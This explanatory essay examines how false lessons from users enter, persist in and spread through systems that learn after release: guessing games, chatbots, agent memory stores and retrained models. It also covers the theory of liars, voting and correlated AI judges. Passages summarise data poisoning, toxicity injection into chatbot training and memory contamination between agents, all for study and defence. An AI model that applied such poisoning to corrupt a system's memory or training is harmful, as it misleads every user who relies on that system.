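# How user-taught errors persist and spread in systems that learn from deployment interactions

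## How a released system learns from its users

Most software that learns does so before anyone uses it. A developer trains the system on data, tests it and releases it, and what the system has learned then stays fixed until the next version. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates a training stage, in which a model learns its parameters from data, from a deployment stage, in which the model goes into live use. The large language models behind today's AI assistants normally follow this pattern. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a drawback in *Learning on the Job*: an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may work out a difficult customer request today and start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

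Some systems keep learning from their users after release. Examples include the Animal game, a guessing program that asks players who beat it for a new animal; encyclopedias that anyone can edit; chatbots that reuse their visitors' sentences; assistants that keep notes on their users; and models that a company retrains on user ratings. Learning from users is attractive because they run into cases that no developer foresaw, and they often know the right answer. But users can also be wrong, and a few lie. A user-taught error is a false, harmful or misleading item that a system learned from a user after release, whether the user supplied it by mistake or out of malice.

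Training data from before release also contains many errors, but the developer chooses that data and can test the finished system before anyone depends on it. After release, users the developer doesn't know choose what to teach the system while other people are already relying on its answers.

### One lesson in five steps

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers staff questions and stores what staff tell it. A new employee who misremembers their training types, "I think customers have 14 days to return things," when the limit is 30.

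In the first step, a user supplies a lesson, though many lessons are not given openly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a small language model that attempts 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, who reacts in words to each attempt. In one version of the experiment, a favourable reaction turns the attempt into training material, so a user could teach the model by saying "perfect" without thinking of it as teaching. At this step, an operator can do little to stop an error except limit who may teach or ask the user to confirm the lesson.

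Next, the system accepts or rejects the lesson. The shop's assistant could accept anything from a logged-in employee, or hold it for a manager. Kongsilp's model learns only from attempts that a judge accepts; the judge that reads user reactions can also return "unclear", in which case the model learns nothing from that attempt. Spark, the shared memory service that Tablan and colleagues built at The Memory Company, passes each contribution through a safety filter for malicious content and a quality gate for low-value content. Filters like these are suited to catching abuse and junk. The 14-day rule is politely worded and plausible, so there is no obvious reason to reject it unless the check compares it with the written policy.

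The system then stores the lesson, often in altered form. When a contribution restates an existing entry, Spark merges it into that entry as supporting evidence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. In the shop, "I think customers have 14 days" becomes "Returns: 14 days", which leaves out the employee's doubt.

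The system can save each lesson with its provenance, a record of where the lesson came from, who supplied it, when, and what it derives from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for exchanging such records, defines provenance more broadly to include all the people, institutions and activities involved in producing a piece of data. The shop would need only the employee's name, the date and the original wording. A manager who spots the wrong rule could then see how it got there and check what else the same employee taught. Expiry dates and periodic review can also catch a stored error.

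A week later a colleague asks about returns. The assistant retrieves the entry and uses it, and a customer on day 20 goes home with shoes that do not fit. This is the first time the error hurts anyone, though a check before the assistant acts could still catch it. Tablan and colleagues instruct their agent to re-read any retrieved rule before a consequential action, and to follow the official policy documents if the two conflict. Agents also report whether an entry was useful, and Spark ranks entries partly on those reports.

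The fifth step is derivation. Overnight the assistant condenses its notes into a one-page guide to returns, which includes the 14-day limit. The guide is a derived entry, meaning that the system produced it from other items. If the manager now deletes the employee's note, the guide does not change. Spark routinely makes derived entries by abstracting over clusters of related entries, so its store comes to hold statements that no agent contributed directly.

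To remove such entries along with their source, the operator needs provenance records that show what each entry was derived from, and derivation is hard to track. Under W3C's standard, using one thing while making another does not establish that the second derives from the first, since a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, an assistant may have had ten notes open when it wrote the guide but drawn on only three. A manager who relied on a log of open notes would then delete too much.

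An operator can intervene at any of the five steps, but intervening later takes more work. Before admission, there is nothing to undo. After storage, the operator has to find the entry, and after use, someone may already have acted on it. After derivation, the operator also has to search for items that may not resemble the original. Lin and colleagues divide the same process into six phases. The last covers forgetting and rollback, which includes tracing a bad entry and restoring an earlier state.

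### Four places to keep a lesson

How far a bad lesson reaches, and whether anyone can get it out again, depends a good deal on where the system puts it.

A shared record is a store of facts or rules that all users both read and add to, such as a question tree or a public knowledge base. An error that one user adds can mislead anyone who consults that entry. Because the error is in a specific entry, a reader can find it and, with the right permissions, correct or delete it. But someone has to look for it, and deleting it does not remove copies that other sites or programs have already taken.

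Some chatbots keep a library of stored replies instead. Jabberwacky, an early web chatbot, "stores everything everyone has ever said", according to a description quoted by Rettberg (2004), and it talked using only that material. Its successor, Cleverbot, similarly saves whatever a user types and tries to match it against something a user has said before, according to its developer (Existor, 2016). One visitor's insult can thus become the reply to a stranger whose conversation happens to run the same way. Each line is still a separate piece of text that the operator can find and delete, but there are a great many to check. By 2016, Existor had kept about 1.4 billion interactions and drew on 279 million of them for replies. Searching those for a known slur is easy, but deciding which are false, or cruel in some contexts and harmless in others, is harder.

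Model weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues, 2023) describes how a user's words come to influence them. The public talks with version 1.0 of a chatbot, the conversations go into a dataset, the developer trains version 2.0 on that dataset, and the public then talks with version 2.0. A malicious user's conversations enter the dataset along with everyone else's. Whatever version 2.0 learns from them can affect all of its users, including people who never used version 1.0.

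Training spreads each lesson across many of the model's weights, which also store other lessons. Deleting the offending conversation from the dataset leaves the released model unchanged. Going back to an earlier version discards everything the model has learned since, and retraining without the bad data takes time and money. A third option is machine unlearning, which NIST defines as selectively removing the influence of specific training data from a trained model; approximate methods may avoid retraining from scratch. Kongsilp's design allows a cruder fix because the base model never changes and all new learning goes into a small add-on called an adapter. Discarding the adapter would remove the bad lesson along with all the good ones it holds.

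Long-term memory consists of notes that an AI assistant saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. The notes usually belong to one user, so a wrong one misleads that user and perhaps the people they deal with. In principle, the notes are easy to inspect. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, correct it, and delete saved memories. However, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. OpenAI advises deleting both, along with any files or connected apps that hold the same information. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but leaves the source in place. The summary that users see may also omit some information the assistant can use.

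These places overlap. Spark is a long-term memory, but every agent connected to the same memory can read what any other has written, across users and models, so a bad note can spread as far as an entry in a shared record. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so a private note could affect model weights. Some memories are not text. Lin and colleagues contrast a written summary, which an auditor can read next to its sources, with MemT-1.0, a system that keeps its memories in a matrix of numbers. To correct a fact in that matrix, someone must first show which updates produce the faulty recall, which makes the repair more like correcting model weights than editing written notes.

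### Live and batch learning

In live learning, the system updates as soon as a user contributes, without review, so what one user teaches it can affect the next user. In batch learning, it collects contributions and updates later, which leaves time to filter and test them.

Batch learning can be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, updates its model Composer. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. Despite the "real-time" in the title, this is batch learning, because Cursor tests each update before any user receives it.

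During the interval, the operator can check both the training data and the finished system. NIST describes a data check that leaves out any training sample whose addition lowers the model's accuracy. Cursor's tests are an example of the second kind of check. If the operator of a batch system skips both, the interval only delays the effect of users' contributions. A system that learns live can still filter contributions automatically as they arrive, but nobody can test the changed system before users use it.

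### Mistake and malice

A helper is a user who teaches in good faith, and a troll is one who deliberately teaches badly. Both can teach a system the same error, and the error alone may not be enough to tell which of them taught it. In the same way, a stranger who confuses the station with the bus terminal and one who misdirects people for fun can give you the same wrong directions.

Users can mislead a system without saying anything false. Kongsilp notes that users often thank an assistant for trying and move on, even though the task failed. A system that treats thanks as approval will then learn from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Sometimes the user has no way to know that the task failed. In one of the test environments Kongsilp uses, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change.

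Poisoning means deliberately supplying bad data so that a system learns the wrong thing. NIST limits the term to attacks during a model's training stage, which includes the retraining done in batch learning. Its examples include attack detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these on data from the running plant, so an intruder can mislead them with false signals. Lin and colleagues also apply the term to entries in an assistant's memory, where no training is needed, and this wider sense is more useful for systems that learn after release. Tablan and colleagues go further and say that confident mistakes can poison a store. It seems better to reserve the term for intentional attacks, because intent changes what a defence has to handle. A troll blocked by a filter can reword the lesson and try again, whereas a helper has no reason to, although many helpers may share the same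 misconception.

### Persistence and spread

Persistence is how long an error keeps affecting output after someone taught it. Spread is its movement to other users, entries or systems. A wrong birthday in your phone's address book can last ten years and mislead only you, while a rumour that the school is closed tomorrow may reach every parent by lunchtime and stop circulating by the evening.

How long an error persists can differ from how long it stays in storage. Any line among the Cleverbot interactions that the program did not use was stored but affected no one. Conversely, the shop's guide can keep giving 14 days after the manager has deleted the note. An error can also spread without reaching a second user. Lin and colleagues use "propagation" for contamination that moves through messages between agents and through shared stores, and also for cases where one stored procedure shapes the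 procedures that the same agent develops later.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study user-taught errors in very different ways. By inspecting a small program whose whole record is readable, they can see exactly what a lesson did to that record, but not how often such lessons turn up in larger systems. They can use theory to prove what a learner can or cannot achieve with unreliable teachers under stated assumptions, but not to establish whether real users fit those assumptions. A sampling audit, in which people check randomly chosen entries, gives an error rate for a whole knowledge base but rarely reveals how an error got in or how long it had been there. Field measurement follows real errors through edit histories and can time them, but it misses errors nobody has noticed yet. Case reports about public chatbots show that a failure happened outside the laboratory but give little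 evidence of how common it is, and the company may be the only party that knows the mechanism. Controlled experiments can show cause because they vary one factor while holding others fixed, but they often use simulated users and systems simpler than those in service. Tests of repair measure whether a fix removed both an error and what the system had built on it, but only for errors that the testers planted or already knew about.

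## Question-learning games whose records can be read

In the Animal game, the player thinks of an animal and the program tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. The program keeps everything it has learned as ordinary text, so anyone with a copy can see exactly what a lesson changed. Arthur Luehrmann wrote the original at Dartmouth College. Nathan Teichholtz at the computer maker DEC and Steve North at the magazine Creative Computing later shortened and modified it, and Microsoft publishes the listing of a more recent version.

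A fresh copy of the game contains one question, "Does it swim?", and two animals, fish and bird. Suppose the player has a seal in mind. They answer yes, the program guesses fish, and they say no. The program then asks for the animal's name, a question that would distinguish a seal from a fish, and the answer for a seal. It replaces "fish" with the new question and puts one animal under yes and the other under no. The next player whose animal swims gets the new question before any guess. Over many games this produces a tree in which every question is a fork and every branch ends in an animal.

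The program asks only for the new animal's answer and records the opposite answer for the old animal without checking it. It also does not check whether the new animal is already elsewhere in the tree. A player can type LIST to see the animals' names, but no command deletes or moves an entry. This is about the simplest form of live learning. This version has no save feature, so its lessons, including any errors, are lost when the program stops. Other versions write the tree to a file and keep adding to it.

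### A dolphin among the fish

Sinclair and Colton's *Animal.Net* illustrates the game with a tree that asks whether the animal lives in water. If it does, the tree asks whether it is warm-blooded, with yes leading to whale and no to goldfish. A player who is thinking of a dolphin and believes that dolphins are fish would answer that it is not warm-blooded, and the program would guess goldfish. The player might then type "dolphin" and offer the question "Is it longer than your arm?", with the answer yes for a dolphin.

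The error was in the earlier answer about warm blood. The program stores that answer only as the dolphin's position on the cold-blooded side of the tree, not as a statement that anyone could check. A filter that read each new entry by itself would miss the error, because there is nothing wrong with that name or that question.

The next dolphin player knows better and answers yes to "Is it warm-blooded?" The program guesses whale, and the player teaches it dolphin again. The tree now looks like this:

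```
Does it live in water?
  yes: Is it warm-blooded?
         yes: Is it longer than a bus?
                yes: whale
                no:  dolphin
         no:  Is it longer than your arm?
                yes: dolphin
                no:  goldfish
  no:  (land animals)
```

From then on, players who know that dolphins are warm-blooded take another branch before the wrong entry, so they cannot contradict it. The players thinking of a dolphin who do reach it share the mistake, and they tell the program that its guess was right. Nobody has a reason to complain, since the game guesses dolphins correctly more often with two entries than it would with one. The mistake can also grow, because a player thinking of a porpoise who makes the same error will reach the wrong dolphin entry and add a porpoise next to it.

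The same thing happened in a sample run printed in Creative Computing's *Learning, Innovation, and Animals* (1976), a set of classroom exercises. The player teaches the program a seal with the question "Does it have flippers?" Later the player thinks of a whale, says that it swims, and answers no to flippers, though whales have them. A pupil who answered yes for a whale would have got the guess "seal" and had to teach the program the whale a second time. At the end of the run the player types LIST, and the program prints the names of ten animals, including the whale, without the answers that lead to each one, so the error doesn't show.

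### A tree with ten flamingos in one corner

Much more of this is visible in a large tree that a University of Washington programming course gives to its students. *Programming Assignment #7* (2008) describes the file as holding about 10 thousand animal names obtained from the website animalgame.com. An earlier version, *handout #26*, mentions only a small sample file, so the course seems to have adopted the large tree by 2008. The file contains the text of each question and answer but no record of where they came from, not even contributors' names or dates.

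The file lists the yes side of every question first, so it opens with the answers a player can reach by saying that the animal can fly, has feathers, sometimes lives in water, eats fish, has long legs and is pink. There are 42 of these answers, the last of them "spoonbill bird". Ten are flamingos, including one "pink flamingo".

The flamingo appears more than once because each player who answered a question differently from earlier players reached some other animal and added the flamingo again. Two people thinking of the same bird can easily disagree about "Does it look weird to humans?", and only some players will know whether it sometimes stands on one leg. In one place, "Is it pink?" appears a second time, after players have already answered yes, with "pink flamingo" under yes and "flamingo" under no. Many of these repeats are harmless and reflect players answering a vague question in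 different ways.

Other entries are plainly wrong. Penguins, emus and ostriches are on the yes side of "Can it fly?" The same question appears again several questions further down that side, where yes leads to emu and no leads to dog.

A yes to "Is it a primate?" leads to "Is it close to a pony?", and a yes there leads to thirteen answers, most of them horses. Some of the people who taught these entries were careful. One question separates thoroughbreds from standardbreds by whether they have a jockey, which is fair because standardbreds usually pull a two-wheeled cart with a driver. But its place in the tree implies that both are primates. The same group has the question "Is it a mamal?", with dolphin under yes and zebra under no. Probably a player thinking of a dolphin was led to zebra and offered a question that is true of both animals. If the website worked like the published listing,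 it then automatically gave zebra the opposite answer, recording it as a non-mammal although no player had said so.

Some of the entries are jokes. A player who answers yes twelve times in a row gets the question "Are you going to keep hitting yes?" Below it are ten more questions and twelve answers, including "God", "nothing", "snow woman" and "i wasnt thinking of anything i was just hitting all yesses!" If the tree is taken literally, a snow man has feathers, is pink, and is some kind of jellyfish. Each lesson in a game of this kind adds exactly one question, so ten later contributions depend on the joke.

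New entries can be built on nonsense questions just as easily. "What country does it live in?" has no yes or no answer, but players had to choose one, and six answers, all insects, are now stored beneath it. "Terg eghyndj?" separates a horse from a mastiff. At least seven times, the same question and animal appear twice in a row, apparently because someone submitted a form twice. One example is a crow "most commonly found in Singapore", and a player who answers consistently can't reach the second copy. "Is it stupid?" leads to a girl's first name, presumably as an insult. Readers of the file can only guess from the content whether an entry came from a troll or from a helper with a slow internet connection.

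These records don't give a reliable error rate. Bored players who press yes every time end up at the opening of the file, so that part probably holds more jokes than the rest. The number of entries also doesn't show how many games reached each one. Hundreds of players may have reached the horses among the primates, and hardly any the snow woman. The 10 thousand names include repeats, so the number of different animals is lower. People have little reason to be serious in a guessing game, so it is a poor guide to how often they mislead an encyclopedia or an assistant at work. The tree is good evidence of how errors become established, and in particular of how much honest work later players will build on top of one.

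### Letting a later player overrule an earlier one

Most versions of Animal only add to their tree. In April 1974, John Walker wrote one that could also delete from it. He describes the rule in *The Animal Episode*. When a player contradicts what is already in the tree, the program finds the question where the old and new paths diverge and asks whether that question could be answered either way for the animal. If the player says no, the program deletes the older entry.

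In the dolphin example, the first player has filed the dolphin as cold-blooded. The second player says it is warm-blooded, rejects the guess of whale and types "dolphin". The program already has a dolphin, and the two paths diverge at "Is it warm-blooded?", so it asks whether a dolphin could be either. The player says no, and the program deletes the cold-blooded entry. The second player can correct the error without reaching the wrong entry because the program compares entries by name, which the ordinary game does not do. Asking whether either answer is possible is also sensible because it would let the tree keep several flamingos that differ only in whether they look weird.

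Suppose a troll plays next. The troll says that a dolphin is not warm-blooded, rejects the guess "goldfish", types "dolphin" and insists that only one answer is possible. Under Walker's rule, the program then removes the older, correct dolphin entry, which stays missing until someone who knows about dolphins plays again. In the ordinary game, the troll could only have added an incorrect dolphin entry beside the correct one. A sincere but mistaken player would do the same damage as the troll.

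In effect, the rule leaves the tree with the last dolphin player's version, whether that player added it or found it already there. So if one dolphin player in ten thinks the animal is cold-blooded, the tree will be wrong for about one dolphin player in ten, however many people have taught it correctly before. A troll who comes back every hour could make it wrong much more often. Walker expected that errors "would be corrected by later players" but gives no figures on how often they were.

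A smaller difficulty is that a program can notice a conflict between two entries only if they share a name. The Washington tree contains a "blue footed booby", a "blue-footed booby", a "blue--footed booby" and a "blue footed boobie", and it has a question that separates "papa smurf" from "Papa Smurf". The rule also removes only one entry at a time, so to clear the horses out of the primates, players would have to contradict the thoroughbred, the Clydesdale and all the others separately.

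Kent Pitman's version of Animal left the judgement to people and gave them better tools. According to maclisp.info, a website about the Lisp dialect Maclisp that includes notes by Pitman, a player could type "find dog" to see the path to every dog in the database. In the tree above, "find dolphin" would print two paths with opposite answers about warm blood. Anyone who read them would easily see the problem, which the LIST command could not show.

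Players could also correct spelling during a game. If a question contained "veyr", they could tell the program that it had misspelled "very", and it would find the closest word and change the record without asking for confirmation. A troll could probably have spoiled a good question just as quickly. Pitman vaguely remembers dialogues for rearranging the tree, but isn't sure that anybody else ever used them.

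Pitman's version guarded against bad behaviour. Swearing earned a warning, after a second offence the game ended and Pitman got an email, and a player who came back had to apologise. These measures would not have stopped a polite player from teaching the game something false, such as that dolphins are fish.

### From one player to a class, and from one copy to the next

A person who plays Animal alone mostly sees their own entries, so a wrong entry for a dolphin rarely misleads anyone else. Sinclair and Colton instead ran the game over a classroom network. A master computer held a single tree, and the pupils' computers fetched questions from it and sent back new animals. What one pupil taught was then available to the next pupil who reached the same branch. The game became harder to predict because pupils no longer knew what it contained, and after a fairly short time it began to guess correctly.

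Sinclair and Colton liked the result and describe the shared tree as a picture of the whole class, including its humour and its spelling. They do not measure how many errors it collected. But because the tree was shared, a mistake that used to stay on one machine could now reach, say, thirty children, and those most likely to encounter it were the ones inclined to believe it.

Copying can spread errors much further than a network can. The Washington tree, which had already been copied from a website to a university, was then copied to Stanford University. Stanford's *20questions expected output 3* is a transcript of how a correct student program should behave. In it, the player's animal flies without feathers, eats nuts, needs a machine to fly and owns an invisible airplane. The Washington tree's answer is Wonder Woman if the animal is famous. In the Stanford transcript it is not famous,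 and the correct guess is "circus monkey". Some player's joke had become the reference answer, so a student whose program did not produce it would have had to look for a bug.

Corrections have not spread as well as the errors. In a 2011 copy at the University of Washington, someone had corrected some of the spelling, changing "peguin" to "penguin" and "blue Hearon" to "blue heron", but the structure was the same, including the second Singapore crow. The copy the course used in 2023 has "peguin" again, so whoever prepared it evidently started from an uncorrected file.

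Walker ran into the problem of stray copies with the program itself. In January 1975, tired of mailing tapes to people who wanted Animal, he added a routine that copied it into every directory the user had access to. About a week after he released it in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. Associates suggested a second program that would find and replace every copy, but Walker pointed out that one copy left on an archive tape would be enough to restart the spread. He doesn't say whether the animals that players had taught the program were copied with it, but his objection also applies to a tree file.

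### A table in place of a tree

Robin Burgener's game 20Q started on a floppy disk in 1988, went online in 1994 and later became a handheld toy. It also learns from its players, but a wrong answer does it far less harm. Burgener's patent application, *Artificial neural network guessing method and game* (2006), describes a table with objects along one side and questions along the other. Each cell holds a number called a weight, which is positive if the expected answer for that object is yes and negative if it is no. The size of the number shows how strongly the object and the question are connected.

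During a game, every answer raises the scores of the objects it agrees with and lowers the scores of those it contradicts. A plain yes counts 4, and less definite answers can count less. Objects with low scores drop off the list of leading candidates, but they stay in the game and can climb back. In Burgener's words, objects "get prioritized, not filtered". In his example, a player whose religion forbids pork is thinking of a pig and answers no to "Can you eat it?", which lowers pig's score. The score rises again when the player later says that the animal has a curly tail.

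Scienceline's *Twenty Questions, Ten Million Synapses* (2006) recounts a more extreme case that Burgener gave in a talk at NASA. A player thinks of a horse and answers "vegetable" to the opening question. By about the sixth or seventh question, the other answers outweigh the first, and the game asks something like whether the object has fur. In Animal, one such answer would have kept the program from guessing the horse for the rest of the game.

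When a game ends and 20Q has identified the object, it adjusts only that object's cells. An answer that agrees with a cell strengthens it, usually by the weight of the answer, and one that disagrees weakens it. In the patent's made-up figures, a dog's weight for "Can it bite?" goes from 5,000 to 5,004 after a yes. A firm no would presumably lower it from 5,000 to 4,996, so 1,250 firm noes would bring it to zero. The patent also describes storing each weight in a single byte, with a maximum strength of 127, in which case 32 firm noes would be enough at the same step size. The table's resistance to a troll therefore depends partly on the range the designer allows for each weight. An empty cell has no resistance, because the first player's answer sets it. Scienceline explains that when players teach 20Q a new object, the game attaches the answers they have just given, so the first person to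 teach it an object strongly influences what it records.

The dolphin example shows the table's advantage over the tree. Everyone who plays with a dolphin in mind adjusts the same row, whether or not they think dolphins are warm-blooded. Correct and mistaken answers to that question move the same cell in opposite directions. This could not happen in Animal, because the different answers had already sent players down different branches of the tree.

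The cell then comes to match what most players believe. By 2006 the game classified dolphins as fish and rabbits as rodents because, according to Scienceline, most players thought they were. Adding more players doesn't fix an error that the majority shares. As a partial remedy, the patent proposes keeping separate weights for players grouped by age, sex or location, so a pig could be food in one group's table and not in another's. This works well for differences in custom, but it would also shield a misconception common in one group from correction by players outside it.

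Scienceline reported that 20Q guessed right 80 percent of the time with twenty questions and 98 percent with twenty-five, from about 10,000 objects. These figures measure how often the game names what the player is thinking of, not whether its table is accurate. If most players believe that dolphins are fish, the game will guess dolphins better with a table that lists them as fish than with an accurate one. This is hardly a fault in a toy, but it would matter if people used the table as a source of facts, or in the medical triage that Burgener hoped his method would one day support. Patients who agree about a symptom can still be wrong about the illness, so a system that learned only from their answers would need someone else to confirm the diagnosis.

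Outsiders know much less about Akinator, a web game that guesses real and fictional characters and learns from its players. Its developer, the French company Elokence, has not published the algorithm or the data. Players can see that Akinator, like 20Q, often recovers from a wrong answer, but not whether that answer affects later players or what happens to a character that somebody invented or described falsely.

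## What theory proves about unreliable teachers

20Q can often recover from a player's wrong answer. Mathematicians have worked out how much extra information a system needs to tolerate such errors, and when it can learn the truth from people who are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. These proofs hold whenever their assumptions do, but users of real systems often break those assumptions.

### Guessing when one answer may be a lie

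*Solution of Ulam's problem on binary search with two lies* (Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc, 1988) quotes a puzzle posed by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. One person thinks of a number between one and a million, and another tries to find it by asking yes/no questions. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, because each question can halve the remaining numbers and 2^20 is 1,048,576. Ulam asked how many questions it would take if the answerer could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi independently proposed a variation, so the puzzle is now known as the Rényi–Ulam game.

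A questioner can guard against a single lie by asking every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ. This can take 41 questions, which is far more than necessary.

A counting argument gives a minimum number of questions. Suppose the questioner has a plan that always finds the number within q questions. There are 2^q possible strings of q answers. For any one number, the answerer can produce q + 1 of these strings, by telling the truth throughout or by lying on exactly one question. Two numbers cannot share a string, because the questioner could not tell which of them was meant. So with N possible numbers, 2^q must be at least N(q + 1).

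For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few because 2^24 is about 16.8 million, less than the required N(q + 1), which is 25 million. With 25 questions, 2^25 is about 33.6 million, more than the 26 million required. This calculation only rules out using fewer than 25 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are enough, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy that uses 25.

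Their questioner first asks about each of the number's 20 binary digits. This leaves 21 candidates: one that fits all the answers, and 20 that each fit if one particular answer was a lie. The next question is whether the number is in a group containing the candidate that fits all the answers and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, ten candidates remain, and each is possible only if the lie has already been told. The remaining answers must then be true, so four questions are plenty to identify the number. If the answer is yes, the questioner asks the same kind of question about a smaller group.

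Allowing for one lie therefore adds only five questions. By the same condition, identifying one of 20Q's roughly 10,000 objects would take 14 questions without lies and 18 with one, provided a question that divided the objects as evenly was always available.

The limit on lies is the assumption most likely to fail, because one misconception can produce several false answers. A player who believes that dolphins are fish may give wrong answers about warm blood, gills and eggs. Ulam's game also assumes that the questioner has the correct answer to every question for every number. A game that learns from its players lacks this record, because its facts come from the same people who answer its questions. The theorem assumes a correct record and shows how to use it despite a bad answer, so it doesn't explain how to build that record from bad answers.

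### When a vote corrects mistakes

A simple way to build a better record is to ask several people and accept the majority's answer. Suppose five people answer independently and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are. Exactly three are wrong 5.12% of the time (10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²), exactly four 0.64% and all five 0.03%, which adds up to about 5.8%. With eleven people, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time. According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as voters are added.

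When most people share a misconception, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, which is how 20Q came to classify dolphins as fish. If 60% of people share the misconception, a majority of five randomly chosen voters is wrong about 68% of the time. The figure rises to about 75% with eleven voters and about 98% with 101.

A crowd's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose each person in a crowd answers 80% of questions correctly. Voting removes most of their mistakes if they get different questions wrong, but none if they all get the same 20% wrong.

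Developers often check material by having several AI models vote, but the models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven families and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters.

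Kohli measured the loss with a standard formula. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

More accurate models can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with known correct choices. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five smaller open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time,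 compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of examples with trusted answers, because agreement among the models cannot reveal the errors they share.

In a live system, independence can fail for more ordinary reasons. Later users may see an earlier answer before they vote, and one troll can vote from several accounts.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

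A plain vote gives careful and careless contributors equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each contributor's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently.

How often people agree with one another gives some information about how accurate they are, even without an answer key. Suppose Ann and Ben answer many yes/no questions independently, and Ann is right with probability p and Ben with probability s. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). If they agree 82% of the time, both may be right 90% of the time, or Ann may always be right and Ben right 82% of the time. Their agreement rate alone can't distinguish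 these cases. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this point about medical observers and recommends using at least three.

If we add Carl, who agrees with Ann 58% of the time and with Ben 58% of the time, we have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Solving the equations gives accuracies of 90% for Ann, 90% for Ben and 60% for Carl.

With more contributors, the method alternates between two steps. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) sets them out for yes/no questions. The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each person's accuracy from how often they match those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving accurate people more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Someone with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)),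 which is about 2.2 for Ann and 0.4 for Carl, so Ann would outvote five people like Carl. Someone who guesses at random gets no weight. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so the method counts their answers in reverse, which makes even a consistent liar's answers useful.

Gao and Zhou prove that under suitable conditions the share of wrong answers falls exponentially as the number of contributors grows. This can hold even if most contributors guess at random, a case where Gao and Zhou show that majority voting can fail. But the proof requires contributors to make their errors independently and to have the same accuracy on every item. Their average accuracy must also be above one half, because the answers alone cannot distinguish a mostly right group from a mostly wrong one. Three contributors who are right 10%, 10% and 40% of the time would agree with one another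 exactly as often as three who are right 90%, 90% and 60% of the time.

Real contributors may know a lot about birds and little about fish, and a troll can answer honestly until the system rates them as reliable. In Gao and Zhou's setting, every contributor also labels every item, whereas a user who teaches a public system one fact provides almost no data for estimating their accuracy. Shared misconceptions also cause problems because the method treats agreement among the people who hold them as evidence that they are reliable.

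Research from 2026 shows how much these assumptions matter. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Dawid and Skene's method also sorts items into fixed classes, but a quality such as helpfulness may vary continuously. *AGORA (2026)*, which proposes another way to combine AI judges' ratings, proves that when the quality does vary continuously, the method keeps some avoidable error however many items the judges rate.

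### When an adversary writes a share of the lessons

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, make no assumption about how the errors arise. In their model, a program learns a yes/no rule from examples, most of which are honest. An adversary who knows the true rule and can see the program's internal state chooses a share b of the examples. They prove that no learning method can then guarantee an error rate below b / (1 − b), except for a few trivially simple kinds of rule. If b is 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11.1%.

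The shop assistant from earlier shows why. Suppose it receives 1,000 lessons, 900 of them honest and 100 from a troll. One in nine of the honest lessons, or 100, correctly teach that customers can return sale items. The troll uses all 100 of its lessons to teach the opposite. The assistant has to guess which side is right, because a troll could have produced the same record if the true policy were the reverse. If it guesses wrong and one in nine customer questions is about sale items, it gives the wrong answer 11.1% of the time. Collecting more lessons does not help, because the number of troll lessons grows in proportion.

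Random mistakes do much less harm. If there were no troll and 10% of the honest lessons were typing errors, correct lessons about sale items would outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one, and more lessons would make the answer clearer. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise? (2025)* cites the known result that many efficient learning methods can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate stays below one half. Helpers who make unrelated mistakes are close to this case. But if they share a misconception, their lessons all err in the same direction, much as a troll's would.

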